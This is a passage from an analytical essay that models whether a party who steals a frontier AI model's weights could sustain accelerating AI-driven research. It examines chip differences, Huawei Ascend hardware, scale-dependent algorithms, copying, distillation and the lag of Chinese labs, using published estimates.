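A handicap lowers the thief's return only if it reduces the gain from every improvement. If the thief's chips run every program 30% slower than the leader's, the effect is like owning 30% fewer chips, and the threshold doesn't move. But if each idea worth a full doubling of software to the leader is worth only nine-tenths of a doubling to the thief, the thief's return is nine-tenths of the leader's. After ten such ideas, the leader can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers as before and the thief 512 times as many, while the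 next idea is equally hard for both to find.

### How small a difference matters

Take a leader with a return of 1.1 and a thief whose λ is 15% lower, with the same β. Because the return is λ/β, the thief's return is 0.85 × 1.1, or 0.935. If the leader's λ is 1, twice as many agents double the leader's pace but raise the thief's by only 80%. Each of the leader's software doublings takes 6% less time than the last, and each of the thief's takes 4% more. By the eleventh doubling, the leader needs about half as long as it did for its first, while the thief needs about one and a half times as long. The same model gives a compounding advantage in the leader's data centres and a fading one in the thief's. (This example and the others in this section are calculated from the law of motion unless a source is named.)

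At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, the thief's return falls below one if its λ is 7% lower than the leader's, compared with 17% at a return of 1.2 and 50% at a return of 2. At the ends of his interval, 0.45 and 2.52, a 15% shortfall leaves the thief's return on the same side of one as the leader's. Small differences in λ matter only because the estimates centre so close to one.

### Tools, pipelines and teamwork

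A thief who takes only the weights lacks the agent tools that let a model edit code and run tests, and the pipeline that turns a promising idea into a trained successor. Banerjee's fivefold example assumes that the thief can replace both.

The agent tools are probably the easier part for a thief to replace. In tests that Clark describes in *Import AI 482*, AI agents tried to speed up code for Huawei's chips, and the results depended on the tool as well as the model. Anthropic's Claude Code gave the best scores, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did well in OpenAI's own tool, Codex. But GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, also did well in Claude Code, so a model can be useful without its own developer's tools. A stolen model can also write new tools. In the AIDE² experiment, agents took eight days to improve an agent's surrounding code beyond what a company's staff had achieved in two years. The thief would mostly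 need to replace missing tools only once.

The thief uses its training pipeline again for every successor. If a poor pipeline only takes longer, the thief's loop slows down but the threshold does not change. If the pipeline loses part of each gain, for instance because ideas that worked in tests fail in the full training run, the loss recurs with every successor and the return falls. In Burtsev's model, such losses directly lower the reproduction number.

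Weaker coordination among agents lowers λ directly. Trammell notes that improving the tools for coordinating agents is itself a research problem. A leader that has run large teams of agents for a year has probably learned things about organising them that are not in the weights. The thief could have its own agents work on the problem, but that would take time away from their AI research. A thief with few chips also has fewer agents to organise, so weaker coordination hurts it less.

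There is a little evidence that some models make better use of extra resources than others. Clark also reports on FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks in which agents get money to spend on computing and data. When the budget rose from $10 to $200, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 45.4 to 58.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, went from 25.5 to 29.6. If something similar holds for AI research, a thief still running last year's stolen model may get less from each extra chip than a leader with this year's model. That is a guess, since the benchmark tests the effect of a larger budget on task scores, not the effect of a team of agents on software doublings.

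### Less familiar chips

A Chinese thief might have to run the stolen model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The leader's software was probably written for other hardware, so somebody would have to adapt it.

Ascend chips can already handle very large models. In June 2026, a Shenzhen team working with Huawei completed further training of all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The run achieved more than 30% of the chips' theoretical computing power, according to 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026). But further training is easier than training a model from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but struggle with the far more complex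 job of training them.

The software for these chips is improving. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe Huawei's software as already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei's newer chips, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If that run succeeds, it will remove much of the doubt about training on Huawei's chips.

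Slow chips alone would delay the thief's progress without lowering its return. The return would fall if every new algorithm lost part of its value until somebody rewrote the low-level code for it. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *AscendGYM* (2026), the source of the tests Clark describes, measures how well AI can do that rewriting. Agents get a working program for a basic operation on an Ascend chip and must make it faster without changing the results. On the 17 easiest of the 48 tasks, about 70% of the combinations of model and tool averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2-fold. Even a successful rewrite speeds up only part of the work. For example, one of the operations takes up 8.8% of the computing time when a small language model runs, so making it 1.2 times as fast would save about 1.5% of the total.

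The small speed-ups could mean that Huawei's engineers had already written good code, so the thief loses little. They could also mean that the agents were not skilled enough to improve bad code, so the thief would keep losing part of each new algorithm's value. The benchmark's averages do not distinguish between these explanations, but they make it less likely that a thief could find many easy improvements on Ascend chips that the leader has already made on its own hardware.

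### Improvements that need large training runs

Some algorithms help a large model much more than a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with old and new designs and compared the computing each needed to reach the same loss. The old design was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and was common before the Transformer. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of about 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at about 30 times that scale.

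Extrapolating to leading models, "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" estimates that changes that help more at larger scale made up 89% of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, measured in logarithmic terms. The main ones were the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped the builders of large models more than smaller players.

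A thief with less training compute than the leader would get a lower return if the advantages of future ideas grow with compute as the Transformer's did. Between the two measured scales, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.42, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would get about 38% of the leader's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over an LSTM at 21,400-fold for the largest models of 2025. Reducing that gain to 38% lowers the number of doublings from 14.4 to 13.0, which would make the thief's return about 10% lower than the leader's.

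| Thief's training compute, as a share of the leader's | Share of the Transformer's advantage it gets | Thief's return if the leader's is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75% | 1.07 |
| 1/10 | 38% | 0.99 |
| 1/100 | 15% | 0.89 |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 0.78 |

*Calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, assuming that future improvements depend on scale as much as past ones did.*

A state with half the leader's compute would have nearly the same return, while a small group with a thousandth of it would have a return well below the threshold at which an advantage compounds, even if the leader's return is above it.

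Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the extrapolation from tiny models spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings for the old LSTM models might shrink the gap. They ran no experiments of their own on better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the measured progress.

Data gains may be easier for a small thief to obtain, because anyone can download the public text collections. As Patel and Han describe, the public collection of 2019 held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers used trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

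A thief can also put off the problem of scale. The stolen weights already contain the results of the leader's large training run, so the thief can keep training that model instead of starting a new one. Scale becomes a problem when further training stops producing gains and the thief needs a new base model.

### Researchers and experiments in different proportions

Experiment compute can make the thief's return differ from the leader's, but only if the thief has a different ratio of experiment compute to researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's function, halving both inputs cuts research effort in half and leaves labour's weight unchanged, so a thief with half of everything has the same return as the leader. If its chips are the same kind as the leader's, the thief also has no reason to split them differently between researchers and experiments, because the best split does not depend on the number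 of chips.

If the thief has more researchers per experiment than the leader, the effect on its return depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The table assumes that compute and labour have equal weight at the leader's ratio of the two.

| Thief's researchers per experiment, relative to the leader's | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.6 | 2 | 3.0 |
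| The same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three times | 2.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ten times | 3.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

*Return that the thief needs for progress to be accelerating at that moment. The leader needs 2 in every case.*

When σ is below one, a thief with many researchers and few experiments is closer than the leader to the limit that experiments place on progress, so it needs a higher return to keep accelerating. When σ is above one, it needs a lower return than the leader. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of one, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

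Chips that run models well but train them badly would produce this kind of imbalance. Suppose a thief's chips run AI researchers as fast as the leader's but run experiments at a third of the speed, and σ is 0.71. If the thief divides its chips between researchers and experiments as the leader does, it needs a return of about 2.6. Moving chips from researchers to experiments lowers this to about 2.4, still well above the leader's 2. Until AI does all the research, lower wages add to the imbalance. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. A Chinese developer therefore has a reason to use more people per chip.

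The near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model implies that a small thief is better placed to accelerate, because the model counts experiments relative to the developer's own largest training run. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips and researchers, training models a tenth as large, can run as many of these experiments as the leader. At σ = 0.71, it needs a return of only about 1.4 to accelerate. In practice, though, it would be improving much smaller models than the one it stole, and would lose some of the gains that depend on scale.

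### Copying what others have already found

A thief that is behind can copy ideas instead of discovering them, by reading publications, examining models with downloadable weights, or using code stolen along with the model. RAND, an American research institute, counts algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, among the most valuable strategic assets in AI.

Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI reports that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

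While a follower is copying, its software improves quickly for little research, which looks like a high return. Suppose the thief's true return is 0.8, λ is 1, and the thief's software is three doublings behind the best known methods. Suppose also that copying those methods takes a quarter of the research it took to discover them and, for simplicity, that the leader discovers nothing more in the meantime.

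| Thief's software, as a multiple of its starting level | Source of the improvement | Apparent return over this stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | copying | 1.5 |
| 8 to 16 | own research | 0.4 |
| 16 to 32 | own research | 0.6 |
| 32 to 64 | own research | 0.7 |

Catching up does not strengthen the thief's research feedback loop, though an analyst who looked only at the first three doublings would conclude that its advantage compounds. Once the thief reaches the frontier, finding new ideas takes full research effort, and it has done little research of its own. Its apparent return therefore falls below the true one and then slowly rises toward it.

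Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's evidence weakly suggests that it makes computing several times more efficient. A thief with a large model could distill it into smaller models that need less computing and run more AI researchers, and its software efficiency would seem to jump. But a much smaller model loses ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled version with 7 billion parameters scored 49.1%. To repeat the gain, the thief needs a better large model to imitate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the measured fall in the cost of running models. If so, the series that gives Tadepalli his fastest efficiency growth may partly measure distillation.

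A follower may also gain less from published ideas than the reported results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested four well-known improvements to the Transformer. The efficiency gains they measured one at a time multiplied to 3.4-fold, but all four together made the model only 1.3 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it performs worse than it did in the Model T.

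A thief that learned every new idea the moment the leader's model came out would still lag, because it would have to train a model that used those ideas, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. If the leader's software doubles every four months, that delay leaves a 1.7-fold gap. If the leader speeds up to a doubling every month, the gap grows to eightfold. Copying lets a thief whose own return is below one keep accelerating behind a leader whose return is above one, but only as long as the leader's ideas keep reaching it. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies copy from smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their models.

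### What the record of Chinese laboratories shows

Chinese developers are the closest real example of a capable follower with less compute. According to Epoch AI's index of capabilities, their best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

That lag is shorter than we would expect if Chinese laboratories relied only on their own research. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has the same staff as an American one but a tenth of the compute. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the Chinese laboratory has about a fifth of the American one's input. If both inputs grow at 1.15 log points a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI, the American laboratory had that much input about 16 months earlier. The Chinese laboratory's software would therefore trail by about 16 months,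 and its models by more, because it also has less compute to train them. Copying is the most natural explanation for the shorter lag, although the best Chinese company may also have more than a tenth of its American rivals' compute.

If both countries have the same return, it cancels out of the calculation, so the lag can't be used to estimate it. If the Chinese return were lower, the lag should grow every year. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the capability gap has not changed much, but the Chinese return could still be lower if copying supplies ideas that Chinese research does not.

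A shortage of chips might even help a thief by teaching its laboratory to find improvements that work at small scale. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that export controls had forced Chinese companies to rely on algorithmic and engineering solutions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* mentions more efficient attention mechanisms and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs make training at most about twice as efficient, though they save more when running a model. Epoch AI also observes that many of the most notable advances, including Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute.

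Nobody has published an estimate of the return for a thief, or for any single company based on its own inputs and efficiency gains. Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 comes close, but it divides a general rate of progress in language models by OpenAI's inputs. Whitfill and Wu have only two years of data on DeepSeek, which they pool with data on three Western laboratories to estimate one σ for all four. Their method lets productivity differ between companies but assumes that all of them can substitute researchers for compute equally well. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares how many papers on efficient AI come from each country, which measures research activity rather than gains in software efficiency.

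The usual way of measuring software progress would not reveal a difference either. One widely used estimate, a threefold yearly gain for language models, assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI's article, by one of the people who made that estimate, calls the assumption clearly false and cites a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Estimating a thief's return would require measuring how software differs between laboratories.
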